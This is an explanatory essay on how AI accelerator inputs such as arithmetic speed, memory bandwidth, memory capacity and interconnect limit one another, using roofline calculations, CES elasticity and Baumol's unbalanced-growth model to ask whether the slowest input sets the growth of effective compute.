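# How AI hardware inputs limit one another, and whether the slowest-improving one sets the pace of effective compute

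## What are the inputs to AI hardware, and what would make them complements?

AI accelerators are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, the large arrays of adjustable numbers behind systems such as chatbots. The most common kinds in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market NVIDIA dominates, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator's inputs include arithmetic speed, the size of its main memory, the rate at which data moves between that memory and the arithmetic units, and links to other chips. For decades engineers have improved arithmetic speed faster than the rest. Computer designers have worried for almost as long that the slowest-improving input limits the whole system, in which case growth in arithmetic speed overstates growth in useful work. Whether they are right depends largely on how far one input can substitute for another, which economists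 already have terms to describe.

### Inside an accelerator

The chapter *How to Think About TPUs* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* describes a TPU as a core specialised in multiplying matrices, attached to a stack of fast memory. The description also roughly fits GPUs. Engineers count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers but only 4 quadrillion for 16-bit numbers, so a FLOP/s figure means little without the number format.

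High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores the numbers the processor works on. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor. Its capacity is the number of bytes it can hold, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel between it and the processor. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes (GB) of capacity and 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth. A chip can have plenty of capacity but too little bandwidth.

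A much smaller but faster on-chip memory sits between HBM and the arithmetic units. On AMD's MI300X, a rival to NVIDIA's chips, the large on-chip cache holds 256 megabytes and moves data at 14.7 TB/s, compared with 5.3 TB/s for the HBM, according to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200*. Even a modest language model takes up many gigabytes, so most of it has to stay in HBM and stream through the chip as needed.

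The links between chips, called the interconnect, also have a bandwidth, as well as a latency, which is the delay before even a short message arrives. A Rubin exchanges data with its neighbours at 3 TB/s, less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth. How To Scale Your Model estimates that each link on a TPU v5p is about 25 times slower than the HBM. On the smaller TPU v5e, each hop from one chip to the next adds roughly a microsecond of delay.

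### Training, prefill and decode

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a long list of numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Because the text already exists, the chip can work on all its positions in parallel and use the weights for thousands of tokens each time it reads them.

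Running the finished model, called inference, has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the user's prompt, again processing all tokens in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at every step, the system stores two sets of intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, in the KV cache. Every decode step reads that cache and adds an entry to it. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, lists the dimensions of Llama 3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights. At 2 bytes per number, those dimensions imply about 131 kilobytes of cache per token, or 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The weights take up 16 GB, so sixteen such conversations need as much memory as the model itself.

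Operators usually process several conversations together, and the number of conversations is called the batch size (in training, it is the number of examples). Batching lets many users share one reading of the weights, but as imec points out, each user still needs a separate KV cache.

Prefill is therefore often limited by arithmetic, while decode is limited by memory, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Large models also have to be spread across several chips. These chips exchange small, frequent messages during decode, so Ma and Patterson argue that the latency of the links matters more than their bandwidth.

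One of the textbook's exercises shows how the inputs interact. A model with 200 billion weights at 2 bytes each occupies 400 GB. A TPU v4 has 32 GB of HBM, so the model needs at least 13 chips to fit in memory. If it is spread over 32 chips, each chip must read 12.5 GB for every decode step, which takes about 10 milliseconds at a bandwidth of 1.23 TB/s, no matter how many FLOP/s the chip can perform.

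### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. In a bicycle workshop, frames and wheels are complements, because a workshop that has run out of wheels can't build more bicycles however many frames it has. Steel and aluminium frames are substitutes, because a bicycle can be built with either.

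The extreme case of complementarity is production in fixed proportions, which economists name after Wassily Leontief:

Y = min(X₁/a₁, X₂/a₂)

Here Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two inputs, and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts needed to make one unit of output. For bicycles, a₁ is one frame and a₂ is two wheels. With 10 frames and 12 wheels, the workshop makes 6 bicycles, and more frames would not increase output.

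Decode on a single chip works much like this. To generate each token for a single user, Llama 3-8B needs about 2 FLOPs per weight, or 16 billion in total, and must read all 16 GB of its weights. NVIDIA's B200, by imec's figures, offers 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is enough arithmetic for about 140,000 tokens per second, but the bandwidth limits the chip to 500. Engineers call this calculation the roofline model. If 100 users share each reading of the weights, the bytes needed per token fall a hundredfold, ignoring the KV cache, and the bandwidth limit rises to 50,000 tokens per second. The requirements a₁ and a₂ therefore depend on the workload and how people run it, and can change a lot on the same hardware.

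Most production is less rigid than the Leontief formula. A more general form has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (α₁X₁^ρ + α₂X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The weights α₁ and α₂ express how much each input matters. The elasticity σ measures how readily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 the formula turns into Leontief's fixed proportions. Below 1 economists call the inputs complements and above 1 substitutes, and as σ grows without limit the inputs become interchangeable. To see how much hangs on σ, give the two inputs equal weight, start with one unit of each (so that output is 1), and multiply only the first by 100:

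| Elasticity σ | Output after a 100-fold rise in one input |
|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 |

For any σ below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of the first input can raise. The ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5, but 512 at σ = 0.9, which is too high to matter in practice. Saying that the inputs are complements is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, because much depends on how strongly they complement each other. It is exactly true only at σ = 0 that more of one input is useless without more of the other.

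AI hardware also has no single σ, because σ depends on who is choosing and when. The owner of a finished chip can't change its FLOP/s or bandwidth, but its designers could have chosen a different balance between them. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that designers should sometimes give up peak arithmetic to get a different balance. Substitution is probably easier the earlier in the process the choice is made.

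### Two meanings of "effective compute"

The output of these inputs is effective compute, which here means the useful work per second that hardware delivers on a stated AI workload, such as tokens per second from a given model, with the software held fixed. Holding the software fixed avoids counting software improvements as chip improvements.

Much AI forecasting uses "effective compute" in a different sense, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as training compute multiplied by a "compute efficiency gain", the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three factors, better hardware, more spending on hardware and more efficient algorithms, and estimates that their product grows about tenfold a year.

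The two usages are easy to confuse, but they carry different assumptions. When factors are multiplied together, their growth rates add, so a slow factor reduces the growth of the total but never caps it. Inputs behave this way at σ = 1. Forecasters also usually count training compute in FLOPs, which leaves out memory bandwidth and interconnect. This is harmless as long as chips keep achieving a similar share of their peak FLOP/s. If slow memory lowered that share year after year, a forecast based on peak FLOP/s would overstate what the hardware contributes.

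### Where the "memory wall" came from

The idea that a computer's parts should be in proportion is older than AI accelerators. In the 1960s, drawing on studies of programs that ran on IBM's machines, the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed rules of thumb for a balanced computer. It should have about one megabyte of memory and one megabit per second of input and output for each million instructions per second. These ratios are in effect Leontief coefficients, but they don't describe what happens when the parts improve at different rates.

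Ousterhout (1990) found that problem in practice in *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?*. He timed basic operating-system tasks on ten machines, and on almost every test the fast machines did worse than their processor speeds would suggest. For example, a DECstation 5000 had about 20 times the processor speed of a Microvax II but copied large blocks of memory less than four times as fast (12.6 megabytes per second against 3.3). Ousterhout attributed part of this gap to a one-off change in processor design, which had raised processor speed three- or fourfold relative to memory. But he also expected memory to be harder to improve than processors in the years ahead, and warned that it might come to limit "some classes of applications".

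Five years later Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, turned the warning into a general argument and gave it its name. They began with the average time a processor needs to fetch a piece of data:

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Here p is the probability that the data is already in the cache (the small, fast memory near the processor), t_c is the time to fetch it from there, and t_m is the time to fetch it from main memory. They assumed that the cache speeds up with the processor, so t_c stays at one processor cycle. Main memory improves more slowly, so t_m, measured in cycles, grows every year. Since p never quite reaches 1, the second term must eventually become much larger than the first, however good the cache is.

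At least one instruction in five refers to memory, so Wulf and McKee placed the memory wall at the point where an average access takes longer than five instructions. Beyond it, a faster processor would not finish a program any sooner. This argument assumes that the processor carries on with other instructions during a memory access, so the longer of the two times determines the running time. This is the "min" in Leontief's formula. With processors improving by 80% a year, memory by 7%, and 1% of accesses missing the cache, they calculated an average access of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Different starting values moved the date by some years but didn't change the outcome, because the gap between two diverging exponentials also grows exponentially.

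Wulf and McKee wrote that their forecast was "probably wrong too", since earlier predictions that computers would stop improving had all failed on some unstated assumption. They worried anyway because every remedy they knew of gave a one-time boost, which delays the wall without changing the growth rates behind it. They suggested possible escapes, including trading computation for storage, which in economic terms would mean that σ is above zero.

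*The Memory Wall Fallacy*, an online critique, objects that Wulf and McKee's argument holds the miss rate fixed while everything else changes, and disputes that the remaining misses are unavoidable. This seems to me the real weakness of their overly simple model. If better caches and software keep reducing how often programs go to main memory, each unit of work needs less memory traffic, which postpones the point at which memory speed limits performance. A single improvement of this kind would be one of Wulf and McKee's one-time boosts, but a steady stream of them would amount to a growth rate that could in principle offset the gap.

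Gholami and colleagues have since applied the argument to AI, and they find that arithmetic is still improving faster than both memory and interconnect. The meaning has shifted slightly, since Wulf and McKee calculated the time per memory access, whereas the AI version is mostly about bytes per second. Gholami and colleagues also count capacity and latency as parts of the same problem.

The memory-wall argument conflates two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the inputs are complements at a given moment, which could be tested by doubling the arithmetic capacity of today's chips, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much more work they do. The second is whether the slowest-improving input sets the growth rate of effective compute over many years. Even strong complementarity does not settle this, because the slowest input may have started out in surplus,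 leaving something else scarce for a long time. Engineers may also keep reducing the bytes that each token needs, or buyers may make up for slow improvement per chip by buying more memory and more chips. William Baumol's work on industries with lagging productivity gives precise conditions under which the slowest-improving input does set the overall pace, and they are stricter than the term "memory wall" suggests.

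## When does one input cap the speed of an AI workload?

Doubling a chip's FLOP/s and changing nothing else would make some AI workloads run twice as fast and others no faster. The roofline model predicts which workloads would speed up. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) proposed the model for the general-purpose processors of the day, and it applies to AI accelerators almost unchanged. It uses only three numbers, two for the chip and one for the workload.

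### The roofline model

Suppose a job performs F FLOPs and moves D bytes between main memory and the processor. On a chip with a peak speed of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of M bytes per second, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the data movement at least D/M. If the chip does both at the same time, the longer of the two determines the running time T:

T = max(F/P, D/M)

Dividing F by T gives the speed that the job can reach:

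attainable FLOP/s = min(P, I × M), where I = F/D

The ratio I is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it performs per byte moved. At low intensity, speed rises in proportion to I, and more bandwidth would raise it further. Once I reaches P/M, the chip's ridge point, speed levels off at P and only more FLOP/s would help.

AMD's Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s of its predecessor, the X2, but the same peak memory bandwidth, because it fitted the same socket. Williams and colleagues calculated that the ridge point moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOPs per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 or less would gain nothing from the new chip, and one with an intensity of 2 would run only roughly twice as fast.

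In tests on four computers with four routines from scientific computing, the measured speeds stayed within the model's predicted bounds in all 16 cases. On a routine with an intensity of only 0.25, an Intel Xeon system with a peak of 75 billion FLOP/s reached 2.8 billion. IBM's Cell system had a peak of 29 billion but much more usable bandwidth, and it reached 11.8 billion.

### Overlap, and links between chips

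The number of jobs a chip finishes per second is 1/T, or min(P/F, M/D). This is Leontief's formula, with FLOP/s and bandwidth as the inputs and the job's FLOPs and bytes as the requirements. It depends on the assumption that the chip calculates and moves data simultaneously. If it has to do one and then the other, the times add up:

T = F/P + D/M

When the parts of a job run one after another instead of overlapping, faster arithmetic always helps a little (in economic terms, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/2 instead of 0). For example, if arithmetic and the job's other part each take 10 ms, the job takes 10 ms with overlap and 20 ms without. Doubling the FLOP/s cuts the time without overlap to 15 ms but leaves the time with overlap unchanged.

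The sum of computation time and communication time is never more than twice the longer of the two, and software can usually bring the total time close to the longer one, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. When one takes far longer than the other, the sum and the maximum give nearly the same estimate.

A job spread over several chips also has to send data across the links between them. If each chip sends L bytes over links with a bandwidth of N bytes per second, the running time with full overlap becomes:

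T = max(F/P, D/M, L/N)

A larger batch can relieve a memory limit, but it doesn't always relieve a link limit. In one of the textbook's examples, two TPUs split a matrix multiplication and send each other their partial results. A larger batch increases the arithmetic and the partial results in the same proportion, so it doesn't help. The links are the limit unless the dimension along which the chips divide the work is longer than about 8,755 numbers. The formula leaves out the latency of the links.

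### A 70-billion-parameter model on an H100

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator two generations older than Rubin, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's datasheet lists twice that, 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, but that figure is for sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips weights that engineers have set to zero in a fixed pattern. The H100 has 80 GB of memory. Its memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB/s, so its ridge point without sparsity is about 590 FLOPs per byte.

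A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights of one byte each, then to write one token for one user, the chip must read 70 GB, which takes 21 ms, and perform 140 billion FLOPs, which takes 0.07 ms. The chip produces about 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Even if it couldn't read weights and compute at the same time, doubling its FLOP/s would save less than 0.04 ms per token.

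Batching raises the intensity because requests share one reading of the weights. With N requests, the arithmetic takes N × 0.07 ms, while the reading still takes 21 ms. The two times are equal at about 295 requests, where the chip would generate about 14,000 tokens per second. The batch size at which they are equal is the same in 16-bit, because the weights take up twice as many bytes and the chip's peak arithmetic rate is half as high.

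The break-even batch is much larger for some newer models. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but different tokens use different weights, so a large batch still needs nearly all of them. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of online notes on decode speed, reports that DeepSeek V3, one such model, uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights for each token. That ratio would raise the break-even batch on an H100 about nineteenfold, to some 5,600 requests.

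### When the KV cache fills the memory

So far the calculation has ignored the KV cache. Llama 3-70B stores keys and values for 8 attention heads of 128 numbers each in 80 layers. At 8 bits per number, that takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 bytes, or about 0.16 MB per token, according to the textbook's chapter *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*. With a context of 8,192 tokens, each request needs 1.34 GB. A single H100 has 10 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 7 requests. Memory capacity therefore stops the batch from growing long before it reaches 295.

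Eight H100s together have 640 GB, which leaves room for about 425 requests. That is well above the break-even point, yet bandwidth is still the limit, because the chips have to read the caches as well as the weights. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the formula for the bytes read in each decode step:

bytes per step = W + N × C

Here W is the size of the weights and C is the size of one request's cache. With 425 requests, the eight chips read almost their entire memory at every step. This takes 24 ms at their combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s, while the arithmetic takes about 4 ms.

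A larger batch wouldn't make arithmetic the limit, even if it fitted, because each additional request adds about 0.05 ms of reading but only 0.01 ms of arithmetic. With shorter contexts, the break-even point still exists but requires a larger batch: about 450 requests at 500 tokens and more than 900 at 1,000. Beyond roughly 1,500 tokens, reading a request's cache takes longer than all its arithmetic, so no batch size can make arithmetic the limit.

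*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, draws the same distinction between the parts of a model. During decode, attention, which reads the cache, is limited by bandwidth at any batch size, while the feed-forward layers, which use only weights, become limited by arithmetic when the batch is large enough.

The table uses the same formulas to show how much each input affects tokens per second for the 70-billion-weight model with 8,192 tokens of context. It assumes perfect overlap and ignores the links between chips.

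| Change to the hardware | One H100 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 295 | 17,800 |
| Double the FLOP/s | 295 | 17,800 |
| Double the memory bandwidth | 590 | 35,600 |
| Double the memory capacity | 1,400 | 18,900 |

More arithmetic adds no throughput on either one chip or eight, but the benefit of more memory capacity depends heavily on the number of chips. On one chip, the weights occupy seven eighths of the memory, so doubling the capacity makes room for 67 requests instead of 7. Throughput rises almost fivefold, although each user waits twice as long for each token. On eight of the same chips, the weights occupy only a ninth of the memory, and doubling the capacity raises throughput by just 6% because the extra requests bring extra caches to read.

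Long contexts make memory capacity scarce again. Zhao and Liu (2026) report in *Heterogeneous Computing* that the context of a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in many steps, can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens. At 0.16 MB per token, one such request takes up 49 GB. Eight H100s could hold 11 of these requests and would generate fewer than 500 tokens per second in total.

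Zhao and Liu criticise the roofline model for leaving out memory capacity. They argue that a shortage of capacity can leave both arithmetic and bandwidth underused, and that engineers who look only at those two would not be able to explain why. In the example above, the bandwidth stays busy because every step reads everything in memory. Arithmetic and bandwidth could both sit idle if the memory held a lot of data that most steps don't need, such as the caches of agents waiting for a web page to load.

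### Measurements of decode

Gholami and colleagues gave an early demonstration that FLOPs alone predict speed poorly. They ran three language models from 2018 and 2019 on an Intel server processor, with 8-bit numbers and a batch size of 1. BERT-Base and BERT-Large process all the tokens of a text at once, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time. GPT-2 has much the same dimensions as BERT-Base and needs about as many FLOPs, but it ran significantly slower than both BERT models at every text length. It needed orders of magnitude more memory traffic because it had to reread its weights for each token.

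The roofline model predicts this for a single user. It is less informative about a busy data centre, and Gholami and colleagues note that large batches and the processing of long prompts may behave differently. Some researchers went further and assumed that arithmetic becomes the limit in decode when the batch is large enough.

*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo et al., 2025) tested that assumption by profiling four models of 1.3 to 13 billion weights on an H100 with 64 GB of memory. The requests were of typical chatbot length, with 161 tokens of prompt and 338 of answer. For OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta, raising the batch size from 1 to 256 increased throughput from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. This was a 34-fold gain, whereas perfect sharing across the batch would have given a 256-fold gain.

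The profile showed that attention caused the plateau in throughput. Attention performed only 0.5 to 1 FLOP per byte, a ratio that hardly changed with batch size. At the largest batch that fitted in memory, it used 93 to 96% of the available memory bandwidth in all four models, and the arithmetic units spent more than half of attention's cycles waiting for data. Llama-2-13B never reached the plateau, because the chip ran out of memory at 80 requests while throughput was still rising. Memory capacity therefore limited the largest model, and memory bandwidth limited the smaller ones, much as in the calculated example.

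But these are old models that give every attention head its own keys and values. In many newer models, several heads share one set, so the chip does more arithmetic for each byte of cache it reads. For Llama 3-70B in 8-bit, this works out to about 16 FLOPs per byte, still far below the H100's ridge point of 590.

In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier profiling with more recent software and two models whose attention heads share keys and values, Mistral-7B and Granite-8B. They again found that attention saturates the memory bandwidth, about 90% of which was in use at a batch size of 256. They also found that saturation depends on the total number of tokens in all the contexts that a step reads, not just on the batch size, so a few long conversations can saturate the bandwidth as well as many short ones.

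Real chips also fall short of the roofline because calculation and memory reads don't fully overlap. In the 2025 experiments, memory reads averaged 48 to 77% of their peak rate over the whole of decode, although they came close to 100% during attention. The chip ran its routines one after another and sometimes paused while the server's main processor prepared the next step. When Recasens and colleagues ran several copies of OPT-1.3B on the same chip, one copy could use the memory while another was calculating or waiting. This raised throughput by 34% over a single copy at the largest possible batch size.

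Fixed delays matter most for small batches on fast chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, serving one user at a time. An H100 used only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while NVIDIA's much slower L4 used 79%. The H100 read from memory so quickly that launching each operation took up a large part of the total time. More bandwidth would have sped it up less than the roofline suggests, even though the workload had very low arithmetic intensity.

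For larger deployments, *Inference Arithmetic*, an engineer's talk on the same kind of calculation, compares theory with public benchmarks of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Real systems reached 20 to 50% of the throughput that the formulas allow. The roofline is best read as an upper limit that shows which input would bind if the software were perfect. Some systems fall so far below it that better software alone could double their output.

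### Training and prefill

Training and prefill lie above the ridge point. A chip in a training run might process 16,000 tokens at once. With matrices about 8,000 numbers wide, it performs more than 3,000 FLOPs per byte it reads, about ten times the H100's 16-bit ridge point of 295. Faster arithmetic speeds up such work almost in proportion, unless the links between chips become the limit. Zhao and Liu consider the links a bigger bottleneck in training than in inference, because chips in training must exchange corrections to the weights.

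Reported efficiencies are consistent with this, though they don't come from controlled comparisons. MatX, a chip start-up with a commercial interest in the subject, says typical models reach about 70% of peak arithmetic during training but only 10% during inference. PyTorch, a software project for building neural networks, reported 53% for training Llama 2-70B on TPUs.

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured prefill and decode on the same chip, a version of the H100. During prefill, the main matrix multiplications in dense models kept the arithmetic units 73 to 97% busy. During decode with batches of 1 to 8, the figure was 6.5 to 12.7%.

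Even these decode figures overstate how much useful arithmetic the chip does. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and a batch of 8 fills only 8 rows of a block, so most of the counted work is on empty rows. At a batch size of 32, the standard counter showed about 72% utilisation for one model, although half of each block was empty and delays in fetching data were still the main cause of waiting. Siavashi and colleagues conclude that a single utilisation figure can make a chip look limited by its arithmetic speed when it isn't.

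Each request goes through prefill and then decode, so their times add up. On the eight H100s of the earlier example, an 8,192-token prompt needs about 78 ms of arithmetic, compared with 2.6 ms to read the weights. Decoding a 500-token answer adds 28 ms of machine time per request, because it takes 500 steps of 24 ms, each shared among 425 requests. Doubling the FLOP/s would therefore raise the number of requests served per second by almost 60%, without speeding up decode. Doubling the bandwidth instead would raise it by only about 15%.

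When the answer is long, decode takes more time than prefill. With a 5,000-token answer, which is common for models that reason at length before replying, decode takes at least 280 ms per request, and doubling the FLOP/s raises speed by at most 12%. In the requests that Recasens and colleagues used, which had short prompts and longer answers, prefill took at most 5% of the running time.

Operators can also skip much of prefill by keeping the KV cache from earlier turns of a conversation. In tests by Siavashi and colleagues, arithmetic utilization was only 8 to 11% for a 2,048-token prompt that was almost entirely cached, about the same as in decode. If the cache already held 90% of the 8,192-token prompt, prefill would shrink from 78 ms to about 8 ms. Doubling the FLOP/s would then let the hardware serve about an eighth more requests with 500-token answers, instead of almost 60% more.

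## If the inputs are complements, what growth rate follows?

A roofline calculation gives the speed of one machine at one moment. Over a decade, arithmetic, bandwidth and capacity all improve at different rates. According to the memory-wall argument, useful work will eventually grow only as fast as the slowest of them. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) derives a similar prediction for whole economies, with workers in place of chips, and shows what has to be true for it to hold.

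### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol divided the economy into two sectors that draw on one pool of labour and pay the same wage. In one, output per hour never rises. For example, a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and most listeners would not want it performed with less. In the other sector, which includes most manufacturing, output per hour grows at a steady rate r. Wages rise with productivity in the growing sector, and concert promoters have to match them, so a concert keeps getting more expensive relative to a manufactured good such as an air conditioner. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

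Whether it slows the whole economy depends on the buyers. If they keep spending the same share of their money on concerts, they end up with fewer concerts per air conditioner, and workers stay where they are. But if they want the two in fixed proportions, workers have to keep moving out of manufacturing, where each of them makes more every year, and into concert halls. Total output then grows at the rate

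r / (1 + K × e^(rt))

where t is the time in years and K is the number of workers in the stagnant sector at the start for each worker in the growing one. With equal numbers at the start and r at 4% a year, the economy grows by 2% a year at first, by 1.1% after 25 years and by 0.5% after 50. In the long run growth stops.

The fraction 1/(1 + K × e^(rt)) is the share of workers still in the growing sector. The economy's growth rate is therefore r times this share, and it falls because the share falls.

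Real buyers have been more flexible than this, and have cut back on what became expensive. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) examined US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant ones had rising relative prices, as Baumol predicted, but falling relative output. The cost disease can still occur, because an industry that sells relatively less can take a growing share of spending if its price rises faster than its sales fall.

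*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2011) uses complementarity to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. A sock factory needs machines, spare parts, thread and reliable electricity, and a serious problem with any of them can stop production. Jones represents this with a CES function whose elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. He also finds that the effect is often smaller than one might expect, because firms can substitute one input for another.

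In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied the idea to AI and concluded that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They cite computing as a warning. By their count, machines have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

### Growth as a weighted average

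To get the hardware version, take two inputs X₁ and X₂ and combine them with the CES function, Y = (α₁X₁^ρ + α₂X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ). Differentiating the logarithm of Y with respect to time gives the growth rate of output as a weighted average of the growth rates of the inputs:

g_Y = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂

Each weight is that input's share of the sum inside the brackets. It is also the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. Dividing one weight by the other gives:

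s₁/s₂ = (α₁/α₂) × (X₁/X₂)^ρ

Suppose the first input grows faster, so X₁/X₂ keeps rising. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so s₁/s₂ falls toward zero and the weight on the slower input approaches 1. Output growth then approaches the slower input's growth rate. At σ = 1 the weights stay constant, and above 1 they shift toward the faster input.

Coey (2025) works through the same result for an economy that produces code and houses, where the weights are shares of spending. He warns that a shift toward the stagnant sector "can't be taken for granted", because it depends on people's preferences.

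The speed of the shift matters as much as its direction. Suppose that arithmetic speed grows 3× every two years and memory bandwidth 1.6×, which are close to the long-run rates that Gholami and colleagues report. If the two inputs start with equal weights, ten years of growth look like this:

| Elasticity σ | Output after ten years | Growth over the last two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | 10.5× | 1.60× |
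| 0.5 | 20× | 1.66× |
| 0.9 | 44× | 2.09× |
| 1 | 50× | 2.19× |
| 2 | 89× | 2.65× |

At σ = 0.5, the weight on bandwidth rises from 50% to 96% within the ten years. At σ = 0.9, the same shift would take ninety years, because ρ is −1/9 instead of −1. The inputs are complements in both cases, and the slower one eventually sets the growth rate. But at σ = 0.9, a forecast for the next decade would lose little accuracy by treating the weights as constant.

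### Work done in turn, and Amdahl's law

The row for σ = 0.5 describes a real kind of machine, one that first calculates and then moves data. Its running time is again T = F/P + D/M, for a job of F FLOPs and D bytes on a chip with peak speed P and bandwidth M. The number of jobs it finishes per second is:

1/T = (F × P⁻¹ + D × M⁻¹)⁻¹

This is a CES function with ρ = −1, so its elasticity of substitution is 1/2. The weights s₁ and s₂ are then the shares of running time the machine spends on arithmetic and on moving data.

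Baumol's fixed-proportions economy has the same mathematics. Producing one concert and one air conditioner takes labour in both sectors, and the hours add up just as the milliseconds do. If bandwidth never improved and arithmetic speed grew at the rate r, the machine's speed would grow according to Baumol's formula, with K as the initial ratio of data-moving time to arithmetic time.

Engineers know a special case of this as Amdahl's law, after an argument that Gene Amdahl made about computers with many processors, also in 1967. If a fraction f of a job's running time becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

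1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

When half the time goes to arithmetic, this factor can't exceed 2, the ceiling already calculated for σ = 0.5. Amdahl's law holds the other part of the job fixed. In the growth problem the other part improves as well, only more slowly. With equal times at the start, the 3× and 1.6× rates produce the following path:

| Years | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Output | Growth over two years | Share of time moving data |
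|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | | 50% |
| 2 | 3× | 1.6× | 2.1× | 2.09× | 65% |
| 4 | 9× | 2.6× | 4.0× | 1.91× | 78% |
| 6 | 27× | 4.1× | 7.1× | 1.78× | 87% |
| 8 | 81× | 6.6× | 12× | 1.70× | 93% |
| 10 | 243× | 10.5× | 20× | 1.66× | 96% |

After ten years output is up 20×, almost twice the improvement in bandwidth. The extra factor of nearly two comes from arithmetic, which took half the time at the start and almost none by the end. Further improvements in arithmetic would therefore add almost nothing, and growth would settle at 1.6× every two years.

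If the machine calculates and moves data at the same time, σ is 0, and the growth rate depends on how long each task takes at the start. If both take equally long, bandwidth is the limit from then on, and speed grows by only 1.6× every two years. But in the earlier example of a training run, the chip performed about ten times as many FLOPs per byte as its ridge point, so the arithmetic took about ten times as long as the data movement. Speed would then grow by 3× every two years for a little over seven years, until the two times were equal. During that time, the fastest-improving input would set the pace, even though the inputs are perfect complements.

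### The same argument in dollars

Uneven price declines can cause the same slowdown. Suppose a machine needs fixed amounts of logic (the circuits that do arithmetic) and memory, that each initially accounts for half its cost, and that logic gets 30% cheaper every year while memory stays at the same price. After five years, the logic costs 17% of its original price and the machine 58%, so a dollar buys 1.7 times as much computing. The yearly gain falls from 18% in the first year to 6% in the fifth. Even free logic would only halve the machine's original cost, so computing per dollar can never more than double.

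The ceiling matches the one in Amdahl's law because costs add up the same way times do. Slides from Stanford GSB (2026) apply the same reasoning to the whole economy: software accounts for 2% of US output, so infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer.

If designers can vary the mix of logic and memory, cost shares depend on σ. A buyer gets the most output for a given budget when the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of output. For a CES function with input prices p₁ and p₂, this happens when:

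X₁/X₂ = (α₁/α₂)^σ × (p₁/p₂)^(−σ)

Multiplying both sides by p₁/p₂ turns the ratio of quantities into a ratio of spending:

(p₁X₁)/(p₂X₂) = (α₁/α₂)^σ × (p₁/p₂)^(1−σ)

When σ is below 1, an input that becomes relatively cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. In the example with fixed proportions, memory's share of the cost rises from 50% to 86% in five years. At σ = 0.5, it would rise to only 71%. A dollar would buy 2.0 times as much computing instead of 1.7, and the ceiling on that gain would be 4× instead of 2×. At σ = 1, memory's share would stay at 50%, the gain would be 2.4×, and there would be no ceiling.

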